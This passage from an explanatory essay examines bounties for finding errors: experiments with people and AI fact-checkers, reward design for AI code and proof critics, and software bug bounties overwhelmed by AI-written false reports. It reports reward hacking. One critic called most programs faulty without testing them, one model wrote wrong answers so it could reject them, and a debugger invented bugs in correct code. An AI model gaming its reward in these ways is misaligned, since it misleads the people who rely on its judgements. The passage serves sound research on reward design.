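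The bonus did seem to help with the sentences that the AI fact-checker got wrong, where people's accuracy was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without. This evidence is weak because the difference was barely statistically significant and was one of many comparisons. The overall figures imply that accuracy on the remaining sentences was about one percentage point lower with the bonus. Jain and colleagues do not report separately how often people caught inaccurate sentences and how often they marked accurate ones as inaccurate, so the bonus may have changed how readily people called a sentence inaccurate.

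The bonus also didn't stop raters from trusting the AI too much. On sentences the AI had got wrong, raters who could see its reasoning and verdict did worse than raters working alone, with or without the bonus. Practice may have helped more. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences was 74.1%, although the raters who took part that time may also have been more able.

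Other experiments mainly measure whether people stop accepting wrong answers, so it is hard to tell whether they got better at spotting errors or just became more distrustful. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues gave each person a small bonus for half of the task and a larger one for the other half. Jain and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that larger payments reduce over-reliance, but someone who trusted the AI less on every question would also have accepted fewer of its mistakes.

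Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. Some groups earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for saying "I don't know". In one experiment with 843 people, those with money at stake consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for the others. They were correct 16% of the time instead of 11%, and said "I don't know" to 8% of the questions instead of 2%.

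With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The penalty made people with access to the AI more careful, but their answers were still right far less than half the time. At the reported rates, they lost about 6 cents per question, when they could have lost nothing by declining to answer. Because the advice was so rarely right, the experiment cannot show whether people with money at stake would also have rejected more good advice.

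*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) comes closest to testing a one-sided reward, and the AI advice in its experiment included good suggestions. The 180 participants identified distorted pictures and could either accept the AI's suggestion or choose an answer themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer, whether they accepted it or chose it themselves. A second group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus another 3 pence if they had chosen it themselves. The second group accepted 13% of the suggestions, compared with 50% in the first.

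Most of that drop was on pictures that the AI tended to identify better than people, where acceptance was 30% with the extra payment and 73% without it. On pictures that people identified better, acceptance was 15% with the extra payment and 22% without it. Overall accuracy was slightly lower with the extra payment, at 63.2% compared with 64.3%.

Some people also gamed the scheme by choosing to answer for themselves and then entering the AI's suggestion. Such answers made up 45% of the total in the second group and 17% in the first. Some must have been honest agreement, but several participants said they did it for the bonus.

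A third group could earn a larger bonus, but only on pictures where the AI had low confidence. They were right 65.3% of the time. On the pictures that people identified better than the AI, they were right 57.3% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the first group. An employer could similarly offer a bounty only for errors in the parts of a document most likely to contain them, if there is a reliable way to identify those parts.

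In experiments with experts, researchers also have trouble deciding who has earned the money. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), programmers worked with AI-written JavaScript code and were each promised an extra £1 for submitting high-quality code. The researchers ended up paying everyone the £1 because they found it hard to judge the quality objectively.

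## AI critics rewarded for finding errors

Developers use reinforcement learning to train AI models to criticise code and mathematical proofs. The model writes several critiques of the same work, a scoring rule rates each one, and training makes critiques like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score takes the place of payment. A developer can change the scoring rule, retrain the model, and test it on work with known errors, counting the errors it finds and the false ones it reports.

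People and AI critics face the same calculation about when flagging a possible error raises their expected reward, and both can earn rewards without finding errors. But a model doesn't get bored, so a reward can't improve its work by keeping it alert. It also has no wages or embarrassment to weigh against the reward. And because it practises on thousands of examples, training can turn a loophole that a person might never notice into a habit. Mao's planet hunters drew far fewer than the eight paid boxes allowed on each graph, while a model trained on those terms would probably have drawn all eight. The AI experiments are therefore better evidence of what a reward encourages than of how far a human reviewer would go.

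### CriticGPT

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on computer code. Contractors planted bugs in code and checked that an existing AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as CriticGPT's reward. The contractors' instructions favoured accurate, thorough and concise critiques without nitpicks, so the reward already depended partly on whether a critique raised false or trivial problems.

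CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also raised more nitpicks and reported more bugs that didn't exist.

McAleese and colleagues then added a search procedure that works much like a payment per flag. It makes CriticGPT quote a passage and comment on it, keeps the most promising versions, and repeats this until there are 28 critiques to choose from. It picks the one with the highest value of

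predicted rating + m × number of passages flagged.

A higher m favours longer critiques. The researchers tried four values of m and traced a curve showing the trade-off between thoroughness and spurious claims, similar to the free-response curves used in radiology.

Training improved the trade-off between thoroughness and precision, while changing m mostly chose a point on the curve. Compared with a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale, CriticGPT was both more thorough and more precise on naturally occurring bugs. Without the search, it also made fewer spurious claims than the ChatGPT of the time, which was trained with much more data and computing power. But it could be less thorough than that model, so the difference might mean only that it had a stricter criterion. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments, often by deleting some, did better still, with a mix of thoroughness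 and precision that no value of m achieved.

Critics trained only on unaltered code, with no planted bugs, did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the reward was less reliable because raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to look for. A bounty would also be less reliable if its adjudicators often disagreed.

OpenAI's later code reviewer puts precision first. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that programmers will stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They want it to make the comments with the highest value of

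P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

A paid reviewer makes the same calculation when deciding whether a doubtful flag is worth writing up, except that here the effort counted is the programmer's in checking the comment. Instructions ranging from "report only critical, certain problems" to "report as much as possible" shifted the AI reviewer's balance between catching problems and raising false alarms. Access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Further training on code review improved it again.

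Even recent AI code reviewers differ widely in how they balance finding more problems against making fewer wrong comments. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports tests in which two versions of Anthropic's Claude Code found 23–29% of the known problems, but only 7–8% of their comments matched one. OpenAI's Codex found 5% of the problems, and 28% of its comments matched. The paper's own system found 12–20%, and 25–38% of its comments matched. Comments on real problems missing from the list would count as wrong, so the true share of correct comments may be higher.

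### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The simplest method rewards a critic for correctly judging whether a piece of work is sound. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond the Verdict* with a model that judges programs written for coding competitions, using a training set in which 85% of the programs were faulty. The model's reward rose during training, but its accuracy on other programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Its use of tools, for example to run code, fell from 4.9 times per program to less than once. It had probably learned to call most programs faulty without testing them.

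Rewarding AI critics only for correct verdicts can work better when the training set contains plenty of sound work. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained proof checkers on a varied mix of valid and invalid proofs and withheld the reward when the reasoning was repetitive or incoherent. Their largest checker's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4%. But untrained checkers tended to accept proofs too readily, so part of the gain may have come from a stricter threshold for accepting proofs rather than a better ability to find errors.

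A critic rewarded only for its verdict is rewarded even when it rejects a flawed proof for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 888 AI-written proofs that mathematicians had checked. At its highest effort setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when it also had to explain the errors adequately. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore lacked an adequate explanation but would still have earned the reward. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all because it treated harmless omissions or choices of notation as serious errors.

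### Checking the reported flaws

The Chinese company DeepSeek found a similar weakness in its own proof checker. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained the checker to list a proof's problems and then score the proof. A rigorous proof should get 1, a proof with minor errors 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw 0. The checker's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is a mathematician's. It could therefore earn the full reward for giving a fatally flawed proof 0, even if it had invented the flaw it described.

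To prevent this, mathematicians rated the checker's reports, and the researchers used those ratings to train a second model. This model judges whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating, R_meta, became part of the checker's reward:

reward = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

R_format is 1 if the report has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score supported only by an imaginary flaw can receive zero reward.

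With this reward, the average quality of the checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before. It became better at explaining what was wrong with a proof but no better at telling good proofs from bad ones. The gain in quality is somewhat uncertain because the second model both rewarded the reports and measured their quality, so the checker may have learned to write reports that this model rated highly. The second model also rates only the flaws that the checker reports, so a checker could get the full reward for reporting one fatal flaw while missing several others.

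Kong and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they report how often each version of their proof checker accepted valid proofs and rejected invalid ones. The table converts their results on 94 proofs kept out of training into hits and false alarms. Each row after the third adds a change to the row above it.

| Proof checker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
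| Before training | 51.6% | 23.9% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Reward for the verdict | 67.3% | 34.5% | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 72.1% | 33.9% | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| More training proofs, mostly flawed | 79.8% | 43.2% | 1.01 | −0.33 |
| About 1,200 more sound proofs | 77.0% | 18.6% | 1.63 | 0.08 |
| Eight readings, any of which can reject | 85.0% | 20.6% | 1.86 | −0.11 |

Rewarding the checker for correct verdicts mostly made it more likely to call any proof flawed. Rewarding its reasons as well raised d′ by another 0.15, but with only 94 proofs, a difference that small could easily be chance. Adding mostly flawed proofs lowered the criterion and left d′ almost unchanged. The biggest improvement came from adding sound proofs, which the researchers made by having AI models repair flawed ones using experts' corrections. These sound proofs seem to have taught the checker not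 to flag correct work.

The eight readings helped less than eight independent opinions would have. If each reading had an independent 18.6% chance of rejecting a sound proof, about 81% of sound proofs would have received at least one rejection. Only 20.6% did, so the eight readings of a sound proof nearly always had the same result, even when that result was wrong.

A second check can make a review worse if it tends to agree with the first. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a case in which an AI code reviewer reported one real bug and two or three tentative concerns. The AI critic meant to challenge the review agreed with all of them and added a speculative bug. A judge then marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

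### Paying for proof of an error

A critic of code can prove that a program is faulty by supplying an input that makes it fail. Deng and colleagues first rewarded their critic only for its verdict, which failed. They then based most of the reward for faulty programs on finding such an input. The critic received 0.05 for correctly calling a program faulty, another 0.15 for producing a legal test input, 0.75 if that input broke the program, and 0.05 for naming the right type of failure. It received 1 for correctly accepting a sound program.

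This made guessing much less rewarding. In a training set where 85% of programs are faulty, a critic that calls every program faulty without testing it would average 0.85 if a correct verdict scores 1, but only about 0.04 under the new reward. After training, the critic's accuracy on a test set of sound and faulty programs rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. Across all of Deng and colleagues' tests, the share of faulty programs it broke rose from 40.6% to 62.7%. They don't report how a critic trained only on verdicts did on the same tests, so the new reward may not account for the whole improvement.

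A controlled experiment supports the idea that confirmation matters. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave a model logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. If the model answered no, it had to supply evidence that a program could check. One scheme rewarded only valid evidence, and another gave rewards at random, with the same average reward at the start of training. Both gave slightly less on average than the model could get by always answering yes.

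The four models rewarded for valid evidence went on to identify 68–85% of the conclusions that didn't follow, while the four rewarded at random almost stopped looking for them. Rewarding valid evidence had made the models better at producing it, which increased their rewards, whereas random rewards gave them no incentive to improve. This suggests that paying reviewers only for confirmed errors can build skill that paying them for everything they flag can't.

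A reward for the final result can also encourage unnecessary criticism. *PreciseCoder* (2026) reports that when a debugging model's reward depends only on whether the finished program passes its tests, the model learns to invent bugs in correct code. The model did this less when its reward also depended on how many of its edits were needed and how many of the needed edits it made. The finished programs passed their tests about as often under either reward.

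### Changing the size of the reward

Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment with code is the closest to a per-error bounty. Half of the programs contained a bug. A critic earned r for calling a program buggy and supplying an input that exposed a bug, and nothing if the input did not expose one. It earned b for calling a program correct, whether or not it was, because no test can prove that a program has no bugs.

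If a share p of the critic's attempts on buggy programs succeed, reporting a bug in a buggy program earns an average reward of pr. When pr is well below b, the critic learns to call every program correct. When pr was twice b, two small models accepted correct programs about as often as before training. When pr was three times b, they accepted only 45% and 52% of correct programs, even though flagging a correct program never earned a reward.

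Bottman and Oblomkov explain that training a model to say "buggy" about buggy programs also makes it more likely to say so about correct ones. The rule for when to report a bug implies something similar. If q is the chance that a program has a bug, reporting one is worthwhile when q is greater than b/(pr). This threshold falls from one in two to one in three as pr rises from twice b to three times b. If half of the programs are buggy, a critic that can't tell buggy programs from correct ones should flag everything once pr is more than twice b. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the harm starts when pr is about 2.2 times b.

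Penalizing misses had a similar effect in Deng and colleagues' experiments. They compared their usual reward with one that also deducted 0.5 whenever the critic accepted a faulty program. In theory, this encourages flagging just as a larger bounty does. On 630 difficult programs, the published results imply that hits rose from 89% to 93%, while false alarms rose from 23% to 37%. Sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.96 to 1.78. With the penalty, the critic caught about 15 more faulty programs and rejected about 29 more sound ones.

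The relative rewards for identifying wrong and right answers also matter. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge answers to mathematics problems. When the reward was 0.8 for spotting a wrong answer and 0.6 for recognising a right one, the model accepted fewer right answers, but a larger share of the answers it accepted were right. Swapping the rewards had the opposite effect.

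In another run, the model both wrote and judged the answers, but it earned a reward only for judging. It seems to have learned to write wrong answers and then call every answer wrong. An employer who pays people to find errors in their own work could face the same problem.

Across these experiments, rewards for confirmed evidence most plausibly made critics better at finding errors. DeepSeek's check on reported flaws made the critics' explanations more reliable but did not improve their verdicts. Larger rewards for flags and penalties for misses mainly changed how much the critics flagged, and sometimes made their judgement worse.

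## Bounties in use for software flaws, research papers and test questions

curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. From April 2019 to January 2026, anyone who reported a real security flaw in it could earn money. Software developers call this a bug bounty, and it works like a per-error bounty that anyone in the world can try to claim.

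Curl's founder and lead developer described the results in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) and in earlier posts. In recent years, the bounty paid roughly $500 for a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit, if the maintainers rated its severity as low, $2,500 if medium and almost $5,000 if high. Someone who sent a false report lost only some reputation on HackerOne, the website that hosted the bounty.

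In the first five and a half years, the maintainers received 477 reports. They confirmed 73 (15.4%) as vulnerabilities and 92 (19.4%) as bugs that did not affect security. Another 311 (65.3%) were neither, and one was still open.

In the first year, only 6 of 112 reports described a real vulnerability, and about 80% concerned things that the rules excluded. Many people reported, for example, that anyone could edit curl's wiki. From then until late 2024, about 18% of reports described real vulnerabilities. The average reward also rose, from $233 in the first year to about $1,300 afterwards, but this may not have caused the improvement, because the launch probably attracted people who sent in whatever an automated scanner produced and then stopped reporting.

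In 2025, the share of reports that the maintainers confirmed fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed "AI slop" (reports in which an AI model had described a flaw that did not exist) and a decline in the reports that people seemed to have written themselves. The share fell because false reports multiplied, while real vulnerabilities kept arriving at nearly the old rate. The running total of real vulnerabilities rose from 81 in July 2025 to 87 in late January 2026, or about one a month.

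The maintainers ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. They also moved reporting from HackerOne to the code-sharing site GitHub, and the number of reports dropped substantially. GitHub's reporting system did not suit them, so they returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15–16% described real vulnerabilities. In *The pressure*, he put the rate at more than one report a day.

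### Why curl's record can't settle the question

Too much else changed at the same time to tell how curl's bounty affected the reports it received. Precision collapsed while curl was paying and recovered after it stopped, but that doesn't show that the bounty caused the collapse. Curl now gets more reports than ever without paying, but that doesn't rule out the money as a cause of the earlier surge in reports.

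AI tools changed the most. Stenberg thinks that almost every report now involves AI and that most are very good. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Better tools could have restored curl's precision whether or not it paid for reports.

AI tools may also have made the bounty more harmful in 2025 than before. With no fine for false reports, a report that takes $50 of effort and could earn $500 is worth sending if it has more than a 10% chance of being right. If an AI model cuts the effort to $1, that threshold drops to 0.2%. The bounty and AI could therefore have produced the flood together, even if neither would have alone.

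But other projects had both and were not flooded with reports. HackerOne told the curl team that reports to open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node.js and Rails, had stayed flat or declined slightly over the same year. Stenberg does not know why curl fared worse. The flood may only have reached the other projects a little later. According to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), its team received more than 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January, more than it could handle.

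The drop in February is just as hard to interpret. Stenberg suggested that some people may have stopped sending reports because there was no money, and others because they had not found the new place to send them.

The people sending reports changed too. In the laboratory experiments, the same listener or grader usually worked under each payment rule, or researchers assigned people to the rules, but anyone can join or leave an open bounty. Suppose curl's regular reporters send six reports a month, one of them real, and newcomers then start sending another 14, all false. Precision falls from 17% to 5%, although the regulars are as careful as before. Most of curl's reports come from first-time reporters, so a change of this kind is quite likely.

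The biggest gap in the record is the vulnerabilities that nobody reported. In 2026, curl was on course to publish 30 vulnerabilities before the middle of the year, compared with roughly one a month before, and its October release alone fixed 22. Many of these were presumably already in the code while curl paid bounties, so reporters in those years must have missed a lot, but their reports couldn't show how much. We still don't know how many vulnerabilities remain, so we can't calculate the share that reporters found in either period.

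### Ordinary bugs reported as vulnerabilities

People who report software flaws often describe a real but harmless bug as a security problem, which is the software equivalent of a nitpick. Of curl's first 477 reports, 15% identified a vulnerability, and 35% identified either a vulnerability or an ordinary bug.

This difference was large in one batch of AI-generated reports. In late October 2026, curl joined a service from the AI company Anthropic that scans important open-source software. On 5 November, the service sent the maintainers 45 supposed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards. Its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

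| | 2019–2024, with bounty | Early 2026, no bounty | Anthropic's batch of 45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities | 15% | 15–16% | 11% |
| Ordinary bugs | 19% | about 43% | 80% |
| Neither | 65% | about 40% | 9% |

By the strict standard, the batch was less precise than the reports curl received in the bounty years. But 41 of the 45 findings identified a real problem, compared with about one in three of those earlier reports. The scanner was good at telling faulty code from sound code but poor at telling vulnerabilities from other bugs, so the 11% figure alone makes false alarms seem more common than they were.

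The comparison slightly disadvantages the scanner, because the maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. They had started to reject flaws that depend on combinations of settings no real program would use. Precision can therefore fall when adjudicators raise their standards, even if the reports stay the same.

Reporters also exaggerate how serious a vulnerability is. Stenberg says they normally rate a problem several degrees worse than the curl team does and almost never understate one. The payments gave them a reason to exaggerate, since a medium rating earned about five times as much as a low one. Arguing for a higher rating took little effort and might have earned the reporter $2,000.

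Money can't be the only reason finders overrate flaws, though. Anthropic's scanner was not competing for a curl bounty, and the maintainers still rejected its description of 40 findings as vulnerabilities. People may overrate a flaw because they found it, or because they don't know how others use the software. A bounty that pays by severity probably adds to this tendency.

### What it costs to check the reports

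Someone has to read every report, decide whether it is right and judge how much it matters, which security teams call triage. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that each report to curl occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for half an hour to three hours each.

If each person checking a report spent an hour on it, a report would take about 3.5 hours of work in total. The team would then spend about 23 hours for every real vulnerability if 15% of reports were real, and 70 hours if 5% were. At $50 an hour, checking would cost about $1,200 per vulnerability in the first case and $3,500 in the second. The average reward in the first five and a half years was $1,220, so checking would cost about as much as the bounty at the 15% rate and nearly three times as much at the 5% rate.

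The burden of false reports depends on how plausible they are as well as how many there are. In 2024, almost two-thirds of reports were worthless, but Stenberg did not consider them much of a problem because the team could dismiss most of them in a few minutes. A long, plausible report about a flaw that doesn't exist can take hours to disprove. AI models made such reports easy to produce, so the time needed to dismiss each false report may have risen along with their number.

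Good reports take time to handle too. Thirty reports a month at 3.5 hours each would take curl's team 105 hours, and Stenberg says that some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for the project. The team refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to get some rest. Since 26 October, it has asked people to post low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly, partly so that outsiders can help judge them. An employer who adds a bounty without adding people to judge the reports may also run short of time, even if reviewers get better at finding errors.

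### Pausing, cutting and restructuring rewards

In October 2026, Google stopped part of its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program, which began in 2022 and covers software that Google gives away, such as the programming language Go. The program's September 2025 rules offered $500 to $7,500 for a product vulnerability in Google's most sensitive projects and $101 to $3,133.70 for one in standard projects. Product vulnerabilities are flaws in the software itself that put users' data at risk, as opposed to weaknesses in how Google builds and distributes it.

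Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty on 1 October and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. It said that automated submissions had risen significantly and that "the vast majority" were not valid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google still accepts some product vulnerability reports through its bounty for cloud services. It had already warned in March about invented bugs and low-impact reports (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

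Google's statement did not include the number of reports or the share that were valid, so we can't compare its experience with curl's in detail. It does show that the problem continued after it had eased at curl, where Stenberg says invented vulnerabilities had almost disappeared from reports by the spring of 2026. Curl had stopped paying by then and Google had not, which fits the view that money attracts bad reports, but the two also differ in their software, reporters and rules.

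Under Google's earlier rules, a panel rated each flaw by the worst attack it could think of, regardless of what the reporter had claimed, and usually paid only once for several flaws with the same cause. This gave reporters less reason to exaggerate a real flaw or split it into several reports, but it didn't discourage them from reporting doubtful flaws.

Google instead reduced the rewards for finding flaws in its Chrome browser. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that some are now a tenth of what they were, although a complete attack on the browser can still earn up to $250,000. Even so, Google expected to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

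A smaller reward makes sense if AI has made flaws easier to find. In the earlier search example, a reviewer earning $10 an error kept searching until 2.5 errors were left. A reviewer who notices errors ten times as fast would search just as thoroughly for $1 an error. A smaller reward also discourages people from submitting reports that are unlikely to be valid, which partly offsets the temptation to submit more of them when reports take less effort to write.

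GitHub kept its bounty but changed what it rewards. Since 27 July, its public programme has paid $250 for a low-severity vulnerability, $2,000 for a medium one, $5,000 for a high one and $10,000 for a critical one (GitHub, 2026). People with a record of good reports can join a private programme that pays roughly three to four times as much. Reporters must also supply a working demonstration of the attack. GitHub says it will give company merchandise instead of money for reports that have little effect on security but lead to an improvement.

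Merchandise is a sensible reward for a nitpick because it acknowledges a correct report without giving people enough reason to look for more. The demonstration resembles the failing test input that Deng and colleagues required from their AI critic. It makes false reports harder to write and true ones easier to check, but it favours flaws that are easy to demonstrate.

The new rates still give people some reason to exaggerate the severity of flaws and to report minor ones. Persuading GitHub to rate a vulnerability as medium instead of low multiplies the payment by eight. Seven low-severity findings are also enough to qualify for the private programme, which pays $1,000 instead of $250 for each further low-severity finding. GitHub announced these terms before it could know how well they would work.

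### Reputation scores and submission limits

HackerOne tried to reduce false reports long before AI made them easy to write. Its *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs* (2015) describes two changes. The company first gave each person a reputation score based on whether their reports were valid. Three months later, it limited how many reports someone with a low score could send in a given period.

| Share of reports | Before the changes | With reputation scores | With scores and limits |
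| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities that the organisation fixed | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| Duplicates of these, and issues it chose not to fix | 33% | 41% | 41% |
| Invalid | 53% | 39% | 36% |

HackerOne thought 14% was already good, citing rates of 4% for GitHub's own bounty, 5% for Facebook's and 7% for Google's. Curl's rate in 2025, which its maintainers found intolerable, was therefore about normal for a large public bounty a decade earlier. But curl's small team of mostly volunteers could not read twenty reports for each real vulnerability, as large companies could.

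HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* later reported that invalid reports had fallen to 28% of the total, and that 10% of the people on the platform sent half of the invalid ones. If those people sent only invalid reports, blocking them would have cut the invalid share to 16%. HackerOne instead let each organisation set a minimum score, and people below it could still send a few trial reports.

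These figures suggest that scores and limits work, but the evidence has weaknesses. HackerOne sells the service, and it compared one period with another instead of randomly assigning the rules to organisations. The platform was also growing quickly. Most importantly, precision could rise even if the rules discouraged some people from reporting real vulnerabilities, and readers can't check whether this happened because the company published shares, not counts.

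We also can't tell whether anyone became more careful. A score can improve precision either by making people check their work or by keeping out those who don't. Selection alone might make a large difference. HackerOne invited the people with the best records to its invitation-only bounties, and 15% of the reports in those were invalid, compared with 47% in public ones. An employer with a fixed staff of reviewers would have to replace some of them to benefit from selection.

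#### A model of careless reporting

*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) uses an economic model to compare the available rules. People in the model divide their time between looking for possible vulnerabilities and checking the ones they find. They report all of them except those they have checked and found invalid. If valid reports earn money and invalid ones carry no penalty, people never check, because checking takes time and doesn't increase the number of valid reports.

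In their main example, 20% of the possible vulnerabilities are real, a valid report is worth 10 to the organisation, and reading any report costs it 1. With no rule against invalid reports, the best bounty is 2.07, at which four out of five reports are invalid. A higher bounty makes people search longer, but the organisation pays more for each vulnerability and receives more invalid reports.

Laszka and colleagues tried three remedies while keeping the bounty at 2.07. A minimum accuracy of 74% increased the organisation's net benefit by 70%. To meet that minimum, someone with 100 possible vulnerabilities, 20 of them real, would have to check about 91, discard the 73 that turn out to be false, and submit the remaining 27 of the 100. A fine for each invalid report increased the benefit by 69%. A limit on the number of reports increased it by 55% at best, and could do harm if the organisation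 set the limit slightly too low or too high.

The fine was the best rule when the model included both good and bad checkers. With the best bounty for each rule, the fine increased the organisation's benefit by 52%, compared with 31% for the accuracy rule and 13% for the limit. Under a fine, each person can check as much as is worthwhile for them, whereas a single accuracy standard is too high for some people and too low for others.

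The model assumes that nobody gets better at spotting vulnerabilities and that checking always gives the right answer. It is therefore useful for showing how payment rules could make people filter their reports, but it can't show that the rules would improve anyone's ability to find vulnerabilities. It also assumes that people care only about money and time. Curl's reporters and Mao's planet hunters show that this assumption is too pessimistic for some people, though AI slop suggests it is about right for others.

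#### New accounts and entry fees

A low score deters only people who want to keep using the same account. Stenberg calls the penalty mild even for experienced users and nearly pointless for newcomers, who can open another account the following week. The penalty also led some reporters to ask the curl team to change the label on their reports from "invalid" to "informative", which carried no penalty.

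According to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, a person whose score is below the minimum now has a single allowance of trial reports for all the organisations whose standard they don't meet, and the score reflects only the past year. These rules restrict a person with one account much more than a person with ten. Node.js first required a minimum score but let newcomers send a few reports. On 19 February 2026 it stopped accepting reports through HackerOne from people without a score, who now have to contact the security team in an online chat instead.

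Strict rules like these may exclude some excellent reviewers. Harry Sintonen earned 25 of curl's first 69 rewards, and every reporter like him starts without a record. Node.js may also be unable to show what its rule achieved. Node.js says it later stopped paying bounties because the donation-funded programme that had covered them was paused, so any change in its reports could have several causes.

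A refundable deposit would avoid the problem of new accounts, because a false report would cost its sender money whichever account it came from. The computer scientist Stuart Schechter suggested in 2002 that reporters should pay the cost of processing their reports. Laszka and colleagues wrote in 2016 that nobody had tried this, because it would deter too many people. The curl team also rejected a fee, because it did not want to handle international payments and refunds and feared losing people with real vulnerabilities to report. The bounties described here therefore offer some evidence for scores and limits but none for deposits.

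### More reviewers or better ones?

Open bounties seem to work mainly by getting many people to look. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public bounties on HackerOne and found that a bounty with twice as many participants had about 2.1 times as many rewarded vulnerabilities. Each person found only a limited number in any one organisation's software.

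They attribute this to differences in what people know and how they think. Someone who has tried everything they are good at will find little more in the same software, while a newcomer may notice something at once. Laszka and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this explanation. Thirty people reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, but a random half of the group would together have found all seven about 95% of the time.

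Because the experimenters knew about the seven vulnerabilities, they could count how many each person missed. Maillart and colleagues had only the successful reports. Their data can show that a larger crowd finds more vulnerabilities, but not what share it finds, how many false reports it sends, or whether any of its members got better at finding vulnerabilities.

Money does affect where people look. When organisations launched new bounties, existing ones received fewer valid reports. Finds also slowed as a bounty aged. On average, the rate 16 weeks after launch was about a third of the rate after one week. Later finds earned more, but not enough to offset their rarity, so people had good reason to move to newer bounties.

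Bergum and Lehr's trainees also found most of their extra signals soon after the pay began, but their decline probably had a different cause from the bounty hunters'. The trainees' attention faded while the lamps kept failing at the same rate, whereas the bounty hunters ran out of easy errors to find and left. An employer may therefore gain more by adding a second reviewer than by raising the first one's bounty, because doubling one reviewer's reward may only buy another hour from someone who keeps missing the same errors.

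### Published papers

Checking research papers is closer to ordinary reviewing than finding software flaws is, because a program usually can't show that a paper's claim is wrong. ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) pays people to look for mistakes in highly cited papers. Researchers at the University of Bern and their colleagues started it in 2024 with 250,000 Swiss francs and planned to check about 100 papers over four years.

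Malte Elson, one of the founders, described the terms in *Nature* that year. A reviewer receives up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs for any errors found, depending on how serious they are. The paper's author has to agree to the check and receives 250 francs for helping with it, and another 250 if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones.

These terms avoid several of curl's difficulties. The organisers choose the reviewer, so a larger bonus does not attract strangers. The fee pays for careful reading, so a reviewer who finds no errors can say so without having wasted their time. Because the bonus rises with severity, it offers little for nitpicks, but it also gives the reviewer a reason to exaggerate small mistakes. The author has a reason to play them down, which may help the organisers judge fairly.

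The requirement for consent limits what we can learn from the results. Authors who suspect a mistake in their data may refuse, so the papers in the programme are probably sounder than similar papers outside it. Every reviewer can also earn a bonus, so there is no flat-fee group for comparison. A more informative version would offer the bonus for a random half of the papers and have a second reviewer check all of them.

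Even without that, ERROR, unlike an open bounty, produces a verdict on each paper, including papers in which the reviewer found nothing. If someone later finds an error in one of those, it counts as a miss by a known reviewer who was paid to look. But when nobody reports a flaw in a piece of software, it is often unclear whether anyone looked.

### Faulty exam questions

The case closest to the grader in the earlier example is a bounty for faulty questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult questions for testing AI models. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released the exam in January 2025. Specialists from many fields wrote the questions and answers. The organisers then opened the bounty to the public until 21 March.

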